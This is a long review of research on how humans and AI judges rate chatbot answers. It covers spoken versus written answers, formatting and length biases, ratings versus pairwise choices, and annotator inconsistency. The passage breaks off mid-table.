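Broukhim and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation. This is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers, as opposed to some raters being more generous than others or ratings simply being noisy. For a single rating it was 0.31 among listeners and 0.24 among readers. Averaging several ratings cancels some of the noise, so with k raters the reliability becomes:

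reliability of the average = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

The ICC here is the value for a single rating. With about nine raters, reliability was 0.81 for listeners and 0.74 for readers, against a usual threshold of 0.75 for "good". The difference between the two media was not statistically significant. Broukhim and colleagues took these values to justify comparing the two groups' winners.

However, these values describe ratings of single answers, while the winner depends on the difference between two answers to the same prompt. Suppose the answers to one prompt deserve 80 and 78, and the answers to another deserve 50 and 48. Average ratings with an error of five points would easily separate the first pair from the second, which produces a high intraclass correlation, but they would often get the winner wrong within each pair.

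In an appendix, Broukhim and colleagues give a baseline for 30 of the prompts. They split the readers at random into two halves, 400 times, and checked how often the halves had the same winner. On average, the halves agreed on 54% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 43 to 67%. Halves of the listeners agreed on 56%. Agreement within each group was therefore about as low as agreement between readers and listeners.

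Each half had only four or five people per answer, and larger groups would agree more. If the ratings are normally distributed, 54% agreement between halves corresponds to about 58% between two full groups of nine. The result of 53 in 100 has a sampling error of about 10 points either way, so it would be compatible with the medium having no effect.

But readers agreed less on those 30 prompts than on the full set. The intraclass correlation for a single reader was 0.085 on the 30 and 0.24 on all 100, so the baseline for the full set is probably above 58%. It could be almost 80% if the two answers to a prompt differed as much as answers to different prompts do. That assumption looks too generous, because for the 30 prompts it predicts 62% agreement between halves of the readers and 70% between halves of the listeners, well above what the researchers found. The result would be unremarkable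 if the baseline were 58%, but strong evidence that the medium reversed preferences if it were close to 80%. The ratings are public, so anyone could settle this by splitting the readers of all 100 prompts into halves and measuring how often they agree.

Two other results are better evidence of a real effect. One is the variation between prompts, which was larger than disagreement among people within each medium would explain (p < 0.001).

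The other result concerns 40 prompts that made sense only with the earlier conversation, such as follow-up questions. Readers and listeners preferred different answers on 68% of these, compared with 35% of the prompts that stood alone. Noise can't easily explain the 68%. With noise alone, the two groups should agree on at least half of the winners, and chance would produce this many reversals in 40 prompts only about 2% of the time. But the researchers also sorted the prompts in other ways, which makes one large difference less surprising than if they had predicted it.

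Broukhim and colleagues suggest that the medium changes how much people care whether an answer fits the earlier conversation. The experiment's set-up may have contributed to this difference, because both groups saw the earlier conversation as text on a screen. Readers could compare the answer with it line by line, while listeners had to relate a spoken answer to written text.

Agreement between readers and listeners also rose when the researchers counted only prompts with a clear winner in both media. Noise would produce this rise, since nine ratings are most likely to give the wrong winner when two answers are close. So would an effect of speech that changed close decisions but not strong preferences, so the rise doesn't help distinguish between the two explanations.

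### What changed when people listened

Readers and listeners both rated longer answers higher, but the effect of length was about 40% larger for readers. This difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Listeners can't see at a glance how long an answer is and take its length as a sign of effort, and they have to sit through every additional sentence.

People rated the second answer about 2.6 points higher than the first, whether they read or listened. Text interfaces can reduce this order effect by showing the answers side by side, but spoken answers have to be played one after the other.

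Readers and listeners differed most clearly in how far apart they rated two answers when they said one was better. The average gap was 41.7 points for readers and 27.9 for listeners, with medians of 34 and 20. If a developer turned these ratings into comparisons and treated gaps under 25 points as ties, more than half of the listeners' stated preferences would become ties, compared with fewer than half of the readers'.

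A flat voice might make answers sound more alike, so the researchers repeated part of the experiment with three other voices. In a second test, they also had the program read out the earlier conversation. Each test used a different set of 30 prompts.

| What people read or heard | Average rating gap when they chose a winner |
|---|---|
| **Voice test** | |
| Answers as text | 41 |
| Original neutral voice | 29 |
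| Male voice from the same program | 28 |
| Female voice from a second program | 26 |
| Expressive voice from a third program | 37 |
| **Conversation test** | |
| Everything as text | 32 |
| Conversation as text, answers spoken | 19 |
| Everything spoken, one voice | 17 |
| Everything spoken, a different voice for each speaker | 29 |

The gaps stayed narrow with the two other fairly even voices, so the original voice was not the cause. With the expressive voice, whose pitch varied almost twice as much, the gap returned most of the way to its level for text. That recording was also about a quarter faster and used a different speaker, so expressiveness may not be the reason. With 16 listeners, the researchers could not clearly distinguish the expressive voice's result from that of either the neutral voice or text. The result for listeners who heard one voice throughout is also doubtful, because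 10 of the 22 gave nearly the same rating to everything.

Still, the kind of audio also seems to matter. Giving each speaker a separate voice widened the gap by about 13 points, nearly as much as the difference between text and the original speech. A developer who sets a cut-off with one synthetic voice would need to check it again with another.

People's written reasons also differed. Listeners used the words "user" and "help" more often, and readers used "detail" and "response". The medium may also have affected how people judged one pair of film recommendations. The first answer was sensible, while the second ended with invented dialogue unrelated to the request. Readers rated the answers 66 and 68, and one dismissed the dialogue as "extra junk". Listeners, who could not skip it, rated them 75 and 34.

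### Training a model on listeners' choices

An earlier study, *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* (Cho, Jedema and colleagues, 2024), had the same people read and listen to GPT-4's answers to 80 requests that someone might make to a voice assistant, such as how to start running. Three annotators scored each answer from 0 to 2 on six qualities, and they completed the reading and listening tasks in random order.

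| Quality | Read | Heard |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| Helpfulness | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Accuracy | 1.97 | 1.99 |
| Right amount of information | 1.72 | 1.59 |
| Right length | 1.70 | 1.44 |
| Ease of understanding | 1.84 | 1.77 |

The last three scores fell significantly when people listened. Nearly all complaints about length and information were that the answer was too long or gave too much information. Scores for helpfulness, relevance and accuracy did not fall significantly, but they were already close to the maximum, so the scale left little room for them to differ.

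Cho and colleagues found that listeners disliked long answers when asked whether the length was right, whereas Broukhim and colleagues found that listeners still rated longer answers slightly higher when asked how good they were overall. A listener can think that an answer goes on too long and still rate it above a short one that leaves out something useful.

Cho and colleagues then collected SpeechPref, a dataset of more than 20,000 pairs of answers that annotators heard but could not read. They combined three language models with different instructions and degrees of randomness so that the answers would vary in how well they suited speech. Annotators had to hear both answers, in random order, before they could say which was better and by how much.

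They used the dataset to train two small open models, OLMo and Falcon, each with 7 billion parameters. They also wrote instructions based on radio journalists' advice, such as using simple sentences and avoiding lists, and added sample answers. When they combined the instructions and samples with training on the listeners' choices, people who heard the resulting answers preferred them to the original model's, or called a tie, in about three-quarters of comparisons.

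Preference training alone cut OLMo's average answer from 211 words to 175, and adding the instructions and examples cut it to 96. Falcon's answers were already short, and the combined method lengthened them from 45 words to 51 while making them easier to follow. Listeners also liked it when Falcon ended with a suitable follow-up question, as the sample answers often did.

It is less certain how much of the improvement came from the listeners' choices. Adding preference training put the model ahead of the version with only instructions and examples by 19 percentage points for OLMo and 10 for Falcon. Each comparison used only 60 pairs, so the smaller lead could easily be chance. Instructions alone cut the answers of GPT-4, a stronger model, from 182 words to 37. With the examples added, 13.6% of GPT-4's answers still contained lists or characters that can't be spoken, compared with 1.2% of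 the trained Falcon model's.

The experiment also lacks a control for the medium: a model trained on the choices of a second group who read the same 20,000 pairs. The results therefore show that preference training can improve spoken answers, but not that listeners' labels improve them more than readers' labels would have.

### Features that count only on a screen

Some of what people judge in a written answer has no spoken equivalent. Bold text, headings and bullet points help a reader find the important parts, and a link lets the reader check a source. A speech program either ignores these features or reads out symbols that make no sense aloud. If people preferred an answer partly because of its formatting, that part of the preference doesn't carry over to speech.

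Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured how strongly such features are associated with an answer being preferred. They compared the preferred and rejected answers in about 170,000 choices by GPT-4 and about 50,000 by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. In a more controlled test of GPT-4, they took 200 answers with each feature, removed only that feature, and asked GPT-4 to choose between the two versions. An unbiased judge should pick each version about half the time.

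| Feature | In people's preferred and rejected answers | In GPT-4's preferred and rejected answers | GPT-4 Turbo picks the version with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | 38.8% and 31.7% | 61.7% and 50.0% | 75.8% |
| Bold text | 7.6% and 4.5% | 42.8% and 16.8% | 89.5% |
| Link | 1.2% and 1.1% | 1.6% and 1.3% | 87.3% |
| Emoji | 0.7% and 0.6% | 2.0% and 1.4% | 86.8% |

People's preferred answers were also longer, averaging 192 words compared with 160. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people and GPT-4 both prefer length, lists and bold text, but that people don't share GPT-4's preference for links and emojis. The human figures also lean slightly towards links and emojis, and so few answers contained them that a modest preference would be hard to detect.

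People may also have preferred the answers with bold text for their content, since models that use bold text may write better answers in other respects. The test with matched versions removes this problem, but it used only automatic judges, and their results varied widely. One open reward model chose the version with bold text 95.5% of the time but the version with an emoji only 15% of the time.

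Zhang and colleagues also tested how little biased data it takes to create such a preference. They first trained a reward model on comparisons in which no answer had lists or bold text, and it chose the version with a list 51% of the time. They then added a few pairs in which the answer with a list always won. When these made up 0.14% of the data, about one pair in 700, the figure rose to 71.5%, and at 0.7% it reached 77.5%. For bold text, 0.7% raised the share of bold versions chosen from 57.5% to 88%.

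The small percentages make the effect look more alarming than it would be in an ordinary dataset. The researchers had first removed all other examples of the feature, so nothing in the remaining data offset the biased pairs they added. The same number of biased pairs would matter less in a dataset with thousands of lists, some preferred and some rejected.

However, a speech dataset may be closer to the experiment because answers written for listening contain few lists. If a developer added comparisons that people had made on a screen, a small number of them could teach the reward model to favour formatting that listeners never see.

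### How public rankings correct for length and style

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, turns visitors' choices into a ranking of models with the Bradley-Terry formula. If people favour long and neatly formatted answers, a model can climb the ranking by writing more. In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the group that ran the site, introduced a correction called style control. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain how it works. Alongside each model's strength, the formula gets extra terms for differences in length and in the number of headings, bold passages and lists. With length alone, it is:

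P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B) + c × d))

d = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Here s is a model's strength and c is the effect of length. The program estimates both from the votes. Because the length difference is divided by the total length, 20 extra words count for much more in a 40-word answer than in a 500-word one. Suppose c is 1, the two models are equally strong, and A's answer is three times as long as B's. Then d is 0.5, and A should win 62% of the time. The program can attribute those extra wins to length and rate the two models equally.

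Length had by far the largest effect of the four features. With the correction, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. The new ranking may not be the true one. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge that length can go with quality, for example when an answer explains its reasoning, so the correction may remove credit that a model deserved. To separate the effects of length and quality, they proposed randomised trials that would vary length and formatting directly.

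By late October 2026, style control was the default view of Arena's text ranking, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a page that tracks the scores. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term to the formula to correct for each bias.

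Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a second public ranking, which corrects for waiting time as well as length and formatting. Users of a chat application occasionally compared their current model's answer with a rival's. An answer 2,000 tokens (word fragments) shorter than the other won 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. After the corrections, Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from first place to fourth and GPT-5 Chat moved from second to first.

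Answers that took longer to load also did better. Scale AI suggests that users may take a delay as a sign of careful thought. Lambert similarly observed that a fast reply can make a reasoning model seem less intelligent. Slow models might also write better answers in ways that the other terms don't measure.

Such corrections work only for the setting that produced the votes. In August 2025 Arena went back to ranking search models without the correction, because style affected those votes differently from votes on ordinary chat. Correcting screen votes for use in speech would be harder. Length usually shifts readers' votes in the same direction, so one extra term in the formula can remove much of its average effect. But switching from text to speech favoured different answers on different prompts, so a single term for the medium would not remove those changes.

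## Rating answers one at a time and choosing between them

People ranked the same bets differently when choosing between them than when pricing them, so annotators might also favour different answers when scoring each one separately than when picking the better of two. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) was the first paper to test this for general-purpose language models, although machine translation researchers had compared the two methods five years earlier.

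The answers came from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. For 500 pairs of answers, one group of crowdworkers rated each answer by itself from 1 to 7, and another group saw both answers and picked the better one or called them equal. When one answer had a higher rating than the other, the researchers counted it as the preferred answer. The preference implied by the ratings differed from the direct choice on 59.4% of pairs. When GPT-3.5 did both tasks on about 42,000 pairs, its ratings and choices differed on 58%.

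### What the 60% consists of

The human judgments fell into nine groups, as percentages of all pairs:

| | Choices favoured the first answer | Choices gave a tie | Choices favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings favoured the first answer | 13.1% | 8.2% | 7.8% |
| Ratings gave a tie | 12.4% | 13.3% | 15.1% |
| Ratings favoured the second answer | 6.4% | 9.3% | 14.2% |

Ratings and direct choices favoured opposite answers on 14.2% of pairs (7.8% + 6.4%), or about one in seven. On another 45.0%, one method gave a tie and the other a winner. That is hardly a contradiction, because someone can give two good answers a 6 and still prefer one.

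The procedure affected the number of ties. Bansal and colleagues averaged three people's ratings of each answer and rounded the result, so answers averaging 5.67 and 6.33 tied at 6. For choices, they took the majority vote of three people, who could mark a tie with a button labelled "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)". Ratings produced ties on 40.8% of pairs and choices on 30.9%.

In the choosing task, the prompt told GPT-3.5 to name one answer, and the researchers ran each comparison twice with the order of the answers swapped. They recorded a tie whenever the model's pick changed with the order, which happened on 47.1% of pairs, so a tie did not mean that the model had judged the two answers equal.

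Three possible outcomes also make chance agreement lower than in a forced choice. If the modes were unrelated but each kept its own share of ties and wins, they would match on (0.408 × 0.309) + (0.291 × 0.320) + (0.300 × 0.371), or 33% of pairs. They actually matched on 40.6%. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, is therefore (0.406 − 0.331) / (1 − 0.331), or about 0.11. Agreement looks better on the pairs where both modes produced a winner, at 66% compared with 50% by chance.

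Ratings and choices matched poorly, but the response mode may not be the reason. Thirteen people did the rating and thirteen others did the choosing, so the disagreements include ordinary differences of opinion. Bansal and colleagues also report that a fourth person's choice matched the majority choice of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one side called a tie. By the same rule, ratings and choices matched 63.1% of the time (40.6 + 45.0 / 2). People who chose therefore disagreed with one another about as much as they disagreed with people who rated. However, the 63.1% figure compares two panels of three, and panels' answers vary less than individuals' answers. Two panels that both chose would probably have matched more than 62.7% of the time, so the mode may still have had some effect.

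In a further test, the researchers collected 1-to-7 ratings with both answers in view. These implied different preferences from the separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs. The scale was the same, so switching from scores to choices can't explain the difference. Either seeing the alternative makes a large difference, as it did with the music dictionaries, or noise accounts for much of the disagreement in both tests. Noise would also explain why the conflicts tended to involve pairs with closer ratings. The ratings differed by 1.28 points on average when the two modes favoured different answers, compared with 1.58 when they favoured the same one.

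Later AI judges also give ratings that conflict with their choices. GPT-4's ratings and choices disagreed on 50% of pairs in a small test by Bansal and colleagues, and *TrustJudge* (2025) reports that answers with lower scores can win direct comparisons. Part of this disagreement again comes from judges rating the same answer inconsistently. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), AI judges rated the same answer ten times with some randomness switched on, and at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most frequent score.

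### One pair judged both ways

One of the published examples asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about peeling. Person X had to be the answer, and each person's name could appear only once. Both answers failed, and neither contained a blank. The first asked whether Person X or Person Y was better at peeling oranges. The second told a long story in which Person X peels an orange and Person Y begs for a sip of the juice, then asked who was peeling the orange and gave the answer.

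Three people rated the first answer 4, 4 and 5, an average of 4 after rounding. Three rated the second 2, 1 and 2, an average of 2 after rounding. The rounded ratings favoured the first answer by two points, but two of the three people who saw both answers chose the second. One of them found the first "kind of boring in comparison". The raters of the second answer mostly listed the rules it broke.

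A plausible explanation is that a rater who sees one answer can compare it only with the instructions. When two answers both break the instructions, a person choosing between them needs some other reason, such as which is more fun to read. But the vote was two to one, so the modes would have agreed if one rater in the majority had voted differently.

Bansal and colleagues say in their abstract that people rate denser answers higher but prefer accuracy when comparing. The orange example shows the reverse, since the dense story won the comparison and lost on ratings. The same happened with a question about the video-game series *Age of Empires*. All three people who compared the answers preferred the more detailed one, while raters gave it a 4 and its rival a 5, and one rater noticed that it had copied the text supplied with the question. Across the larger dataset, chosen and rejected answers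 both averaged 49.5 words and had similarly varied vocabulary. The claim that each mode rewards particular qualities therefore rests on a few explained examples, not all of which fit the pattern described in the abstract.

### Which trained system looks better

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices. Alpaca-7B generated 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest for each instruction. Human annotators compared the selected answers with those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and a tie counted as half a win.

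When the annotators chose between answers, a random Alpaca answer won 33.9% of the time. Answers selected by the ratings-trained model won 39.2%, and those selected by the choice-trained model won 45.1%. When the annotators rated answers instead, the order narrowly reversed, with the ratings-trained model improving on random selection by 5.0 points and the choice-trained model by 4.3. With 553 instructions, each win rate has a sampling error of about 4 points either way, so the gap under ratings is too small to separate the two models. The annotators showed a clear preference for the choice-trained model only when they chose between answers.

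The crossover is clearer with GPT-3.5 as the evaluator, at least when a smaller reward model selects the answers:

| Win rate against DaVinci-003, judged by GPT-3.5 | Trained on ratings | Trained on choices |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 64 answers, judged by choosing | 43.9% | 47.3% |
| Best of 64 answers, judged by rating | 47.7% | 42.0% |
| Alpaca retrained on selected answers, judged by choosing | 42.0% | 43.3% |
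| Alpaca retrained on selected answers, judged by rating | 44.0% | 43.0% |

In every case, the system did better when the evaluation used the same mode as its training labels. The pattern remained when the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons before training so that both reward models used the same formula. The labels themselves must therefore have differed. But GPT-3.5 both supplied those labels and judged the results. Each reward model may have learned GPT-3.5's tendencies in one mode, and GPT-3.5 would then have favoured the same tendencies when it judged in that mode. The crossover nearly disappears in the human results, which avoid this circularity.

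### Both kinds of label from the same people

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had the same annotators rate answers and choose between them. For each prompt, three to five people saw two answers, rated each on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities, and then said which was better and by how much. They could reject both answers as invalid but could not mark them as equal.

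Here the modes agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. But annotators had just rated both answers, so they probably wanted their choice to fit those ratings. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators still showed a consistent preference 45.5% of the time. This supports the view that in many ties, annotators do prefer one answer but the scale is too coarse to record it.

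The team trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one answer is known or judged to be better:

| Labels used for training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Choices, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Choices, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then choices weighted by strength | 93.7 |

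To account for strength of preference, Wang and colleagues multiplied the Bradley-Terry penalty by 1, 2 or 3, so that a mistake on a "much better" pair counted three times as much as one on a "slightly better" pair. The weighting closed most of the gap with ratings, which suggests that the common practice of keeping only the winner discards useful information. Strength may matter less for ranking finished models. *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a commercial language model, describes evaluations in which annotators also score both answers before choosing. Counting strong and slight preferences equally did not change how the models ranked.

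Wang and colleagues conclude that ratings and choices work about equally well if training uses all the information in them, and that they work better together. The 0.3-point gap between ratings and weighted choices is too small to matter, particularly as the team used RewardBench scores to decide which saved version of each model to report. The amounts of data also differed, since the original dataset had about 10,000 prompts but only 7,118 pairs remained after the team removed those on which annotators disagreed widely or had no clear overall preference.

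Training on choices gave no advantage on RewardBench, even though the benchmark tests whether a model can pick the better of two answers. In the Alpaca experiment, by contrast, human choices did favour training on choices. One possible reason is that annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference rated each answer while seeing the other, so their ratings already contained a comparison.

### Whether comparisons are more reliable

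Researchers often say that people judge more reliably when they compare answers than when they rate them one at a time. They argue that people use rating scales differently, but a generous and a severe annotator can still agree on which of two answers is better. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 experts to rate Chinese paintings from 1 to 5. The experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of paintings they scored 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%.

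Each expert rated 50 paintings and, after a two-day break, compared 612 pairs of the same paintings. Zhao and colleagues converted each expert's ratings into implied choices, so that differences in how generously the experts rated would not affect the comparison between the two methods. The experts still agreed with each other more when they compared paintings directly.

Two experiments on translation found smaller differences. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) had 16 students rate translations and 14 others compare them, with some items repeated. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators either mark the errors in one translation at a time or choose between two. The same three people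 judged each text in every mode.

| Agreement, corrected for chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | One at a time | Choosing between two |
|---|---|---|
| Between experts, paintings (Zhao and colleagues) | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Between students, translations (Kreutzer and colleagues) | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Students with themselves on repeated items (Kreutzer and colleagues) | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Between translators, Chinese to English (Song and colleagues) | 0.22 | 0.24 |
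| Between translators, English to German (Song and colleagues) | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Choosing does better than rating in every row, but often only slightly. The larger gap in how consistently each student answered was not statistically significant. After Kreutzer and colleagues adjusted for how each student used the scale, agreement between students on ratings rose to 0.28, higher than for choices. Reward models trained on the adjusted ratings also predicted translation quality better than those trained on choices.

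Seeing both translations together seems to matter more than being asked to choose between them. When Song and colleagues had translators mark errors in two translations side by side, agreement was higher than for plain choices, at 0.25 for Chinese to English and 0.36 for English to German.

Comparisons can also take much more time in total. A typical expert took 21 to 28 seconds to judge a pair of paintings and 12 to 46 seconds to rate one painting, but there were so many more pairs than paintings that the comparisons took about 108 hours and the ratings about 7. For the money spent on comparisons, a developer could hire many more people to rate and average their scores. Ratings may not keep this advantage when fewer comparisons are used. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that eight people judging image captions were faster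 and more consistent when comparing than when rating, though the reliability test left out tied ratings. Models trained on ratings performed almost identically to models trained on the same number of comparisons, with rank correlations with human scores of 0.812 and 0.804.

Reliability figures from different datasets are hard to compare because they depend heavily on which pairs people judge. Kreutzer and colleagues picked pairs of translations that differed widely in quality, while Song and colleagues picked systems of similar quality. Filtering has an even larger effect. In HelpSteer2-Preference, removing outlying answers and unclear pairs raised agreement from 0.489 on the raw preferences to 0.878, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more. According to *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), the close pairs that dominate measures of inconsistency in AI judges are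 often the ones that matter least for ranking systems correctly.

### Consistent answers to the wrong question

Even if comparisons were much more reliable than ratings, that would not show that they better measure the quality a developer wants to train, because annotators can also agree on an appealing but irrelevant feature.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether changes in style would sway four AI judges. They rewrote the answer that a judge had ranked lower so that it sounded more assertive, elaborate or flattering, without changing its facts. The judges reversed their preference in about 35% of cases when they chose between the two answers, but in only 9% when they scored each answer separately.

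Ratings might be less affected by such tricks merely because they are too coarse to reflect them. Tripathi and colleagues tested this with format instructions that a program could check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. When both answers followed every instruction, the model judges gave them equal scores 85 to 93% of the time, but declared a tie in only 2 to 7% of direct comparisons. When one answer broke an instruction, the judges usually identified the better one with either method. Adding an assertive tone to the worse answer then made choices much less accurate, especially when that answer had broken only one or two instructions, while ratings stayed about as accurate as before. In this test, ratings were therefore more valid as well as less sensitive to style, though people might not respond as these models did.

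Seeing the alternative can also make a judgment more accurate. In *MENLO* (2025), which covers 47 languages, AI judges with detailed grading criteria graded answers better when they saw two together. Song and colleagues found a similar benefit for translators. When two Chinese-to-English translations shared an error, translators marked the same passage in both 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately and 67% of the time if they saw them side by side.

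Which mode is more valid also depends on how the developer will use the labels. When a rater chooses between two bad answers, the label shows which one they preferred but not that both were bad. Wang and colleagues point out that a model trained on ratings gives scores with a fixed meaning, so a developer can use it to discard every answer below some standard. Bradley-Terry scores only rank answers to the same prompt, which is enough for picking the best of 64 answers.

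Most chatbot users see only one answer, so rating answers one at a time resembles their situation more closely than choosing between them does. However, they may be satisfied with a mistake that a comparison would have exposed. A program can check which method gives the right label when the task is to follow formatting rules, but for a poem or advice, a developer first has to decide whether the label should predict the user's immediate reaction or the judgment they would make after seeing a better answer.

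## Repeated and reworded questions in existing feedback datasets

Developers seldom ask annotators the same question twice on purpose, but large datasets contain some repeats. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (also circulated as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two datasets for cases where one person had scored the same or nearly the same item more than once. They argue that developers should check whether the scores reflect preferences at all before deciding how to combine annotators' preferences.

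### What the two datasets contain

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people talk to 21 language models about subjects of their own choice, including controversial ones. Up to four models replied to a participant's first message. The participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it. The model with the highest score then continued the conversation, giving two replies to rate at each later turn. These replies were generated with some randomness, but the instructions limited them to about 50 words, so the two replies to a simple message could easily be identical.

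Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked 100 people in the United States to rate prompts instead of answers. For each of 150 prompts, participants imagined an AI assistant giving a helpful and accurate reply, then rated the harm from 0 (a question about the weather) to 100 (a request for help with child trafficking). A language model had written 11 versions of each of 5,692 starting prompts, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. A selection program then picked the 150, with at most two versions of any one original. Each person rated each prompt once, so the dataset can be used to test rewording but not repetition.

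### Similar items with different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues found similar items with software that turns each text into a list of numbers and scores the similarity of two lists, with 1 for identical texts. They required a similarity of 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where no two prompts are the same. They called two scores from one person inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

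| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of similar items scored by one person | 683 | 673 |
| Scores at least 15 points apart | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| People with at least one such gap | 103 (27%) | 91 (91%) |

Some of the gaps are very large. One PRISM participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored the same accurate answer about geocaching, a treasure hunt played with GPS, once at 89 and once at 15.

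But neither percentage measures how often people contradict themselves. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical answers. In the other 71, the answers differed at least slightly, so the person may have had a reason to prefer one. Calculating a retest rate would also require knowing how many identical answers received similar scores, and Ghafouri and colleagues analysed only the inconsistent ones. In an appendix, Kirk and colleagues compared the scores that the same person gave to identical answers to the same prompt, and found that they were close together. They advise treating gaps of 5 to 10 points as ties.

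Some of the repeats may also have appeared at the same turn. In one, the participant thanks the model for its advice, and the reply mentions the investment tips the model has just given. A model is unlikely to write that exact reply in two conversations, so the participant probably saw two copies at the same turn and scored them 100 and 50. In four of the nine published PRISM examples, one score is exactly 50, the middle of the scale. If the slider started there, some people who saw two identical replies may have rated one and not moved the slider for the other. Duplicates at a single turn can't fully explain the greeting, since a model gave at most two replies at a turn and the person scored three.

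In PluriHarms, the software matched some prompts that people had good reason to rate differently. Seven pairs of prompts passed the 0.7 threshold, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in four of them one prompt was more harmful than the other. For example, one prompt asked for a story about children tormenting a cat, and its partner asked for a more graphic version. In about 106 of the 240 apparent inconsistencies, people had given the more harmful prompt in one of these four pairs a higher harm score. Those ratings are consistent, and excluding them leaves about 134 inconsistencies, or 20% of the 673 pairs of ratings.

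People gave the version expected to be less harmful a harm score more than 15 points higher than the other version in 31 of the 392 comparisons on these pairs (7.9%). One person gave the milder cat story 100 and the graphic one 6. The share was highest, at 11.2%, for two questions about objects that people use to injure themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues expected a lower harm score when the user wanted to avoid the risks, but an annotator could reasonably suspect that this stated purpose was an excuse.

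### The same request in other words

The other three pairs test the effect of wording more clearly, because Ghafouri and colleagues judged that both prompts in each pair made the same request. Of 281 comparisons, 70.8% showed a difference of at most 15 points, 12.5% a difference of 16 to 30 points, and 16.7% a difference of more than 30.

| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm score, first wording | Average harm score, second wording | More than 30 points apart |
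|---|---|---|---|
| Education of executives at a bank | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding security weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

One annotator gave the first reactor prompt 100 and the second 0, although both asked for help defeating the reactor's protections and differed mainly in their technical terms.

Small random errors can't explain this distribution. If the differences followed a single bell curve, with 29% of comparisons more than 15 points apart, only about 3 or 4% would be more than 30 points apart. The actual share was over four times as high. Most people's answers were fairly steady, but a minority changed theirs by very large amounts.

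It is unclear whether the wording caused those changes, because nobody rated the same prompt twice in the same words. For the app prompts, upward and downward changes nearly cancelled out, leaving the two averages almost equal, as would happen if people were simply inconsistent. For the reactor prompts, the average fell by 15 points. Random changes in both directions would be unlikely to cause a drop that large, so the wording probably did affect those scores.

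But annotators may not have seen the two reactor prompts as equivalent, because the second described the aim as getting more power out of the reactor, which can sound like a legitimate engineering goal. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and a panel of annotators might have disagreed. The two versions of the disease problem raised the same difficulty.

Ghafouri and colleagues also ran their own survey, in which fifteen people rated two pairs of reworded harm prompts and some PRISM-style answers. The average score shifted by 17.7 points between wordings, and one of the two shifts was statistically significant (p = 0.025). Two participants (about 13%) had a gap of 15 points or more.

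These results are hard to reconcile. The reported average and spread imply that one pair shifted by at least 25 points. If only two of the 15 people moved by 15 points or more, both must have crossed the whole scale, and everyone else must have moved almost 15 points in the same direction. In any case, two pairs of prompts are too few to estimate how often rewording matters.

### Four kinds of answer

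Ghafouri and colleagues trace the problem to political surveys. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) compared the answers the same people gave to the same policy questions at different times. For many people on many issues, the correlation was close to zero. Converse concluded that they had no opinion to report and called their answers non-attitudes. People may give such answers to cooperate or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey results change considerably when a "don't know" option is offered.

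Ghafouri and colleagues propose four categories for annotators' answers, including non-attitudes and constructed preferences. A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, as many of the bettors seem to have done. They tried out the categories on 44 cases from PRISM in which one person's scores for the same answer from the same model differed by at least 15 points.

| Category | What it means | Proposed test | What a developer should do | PRISM cases |
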